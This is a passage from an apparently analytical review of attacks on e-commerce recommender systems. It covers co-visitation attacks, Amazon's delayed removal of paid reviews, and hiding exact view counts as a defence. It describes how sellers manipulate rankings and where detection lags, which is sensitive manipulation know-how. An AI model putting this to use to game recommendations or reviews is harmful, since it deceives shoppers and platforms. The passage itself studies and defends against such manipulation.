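A platform has more information for detecting attacks than most offline experiments give a defender, including when each action took place and which network address it came from. Yang, Gong and Cai suggest looking for an unpopular item that suddenly shares many visits with certain other items. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest looking for many users at one address who all watch the same video. Neither team could test its proposal on a platform's records, so neither reports detection rates.

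Amazon's deletions give some idea of how well detection works in practice. According to He and colleagues, Amazon eventually removed about half of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. The share of fake reviews it caught is unknown, because these products also had genuine reviews and nobody knows the exact mix. The deletions seemed well targeted, but they came on average more than 100 days after the reviews appeared. Recruitment campaigns lasted 23 days on average, so a seller could often finish a campaign and benefit from the extra sales before Amazon reacted.

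Deleting a review also doesn't necessarily remove the purchase behind it from the recommender's data. If a platform's review team doesn't share its findings with the recommendation team, the recommender could keep learning from customers whom the review team has identified as paid reviewers. It isn't publicly known whether this happens at Amazon.

Platforms can also weaken attacks by hiding information. In simulations, Yang, Gong and Cai replaced exact view counts with ranges 2,000 views wide. The effect of their attack fell by about 40% because the attacker could no longer tell how many co-visits each anchor required and wasted some. This measure has little downside for the platform, though it would not stop an attacker with enough visits to spare.

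### Whether real attackers use simpler methods

The manipulation described in this section relies on volume and simple connections between items. Review sellers recruit as many buyers as they can afford, and there is no sign that they train a surrogate model or use reinforcement learning to choose what else those buyers purchase.

Simple methods might be enough, because in several offline experiments profiles built from random or popular items achieved much of what optimised profiles did. The camping shop's co-visit figures also suggest this, since a seller who needs only seven visits has little reason to optimise them. Buying reviews is also a safer investment than an attack aimed only at recommendations, because the seller can gain from better ratings and a higher place in search results even if the recommendations do not change.

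Better planning can still help when the number of actions is limited. In simulations, Yang, Gong and Cai's method of choosing anchors did substantially better than picking the most popular items or random ones. In their live attack, they also adapted to the target in a basic way, by dropping anchors that did not respond. The method required public information and ordinary optimisation, but not a copy of the platform's model or its users' histories.

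Some sellers may use more advanced methods than those in the known cases. He and colleagues found sellers through publicly searchable recruitment posts on Facebook, so their sample includes campaigns that Amazon's own detection missed. But a seller who ran a private network of accounts would not have needed to post there and so could not have entered the sample. Almost none of the sellers they found were well-known brands. Such brands might not buy reviews, or they might use more private channels.

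The same bias affects evidence from platforms and prosecutors, who can describe only the manipulation they have noticed. A large burst of similar activity is easier to notice than a few well-chosen actions spread over months. Platforms also have commercial reasons not to disclose some of what they find. The known cases show that crude manipulation is common and can be profitable, but they aren't enough to estimate how often anyone carries out the kind of attack the offline papers describe.
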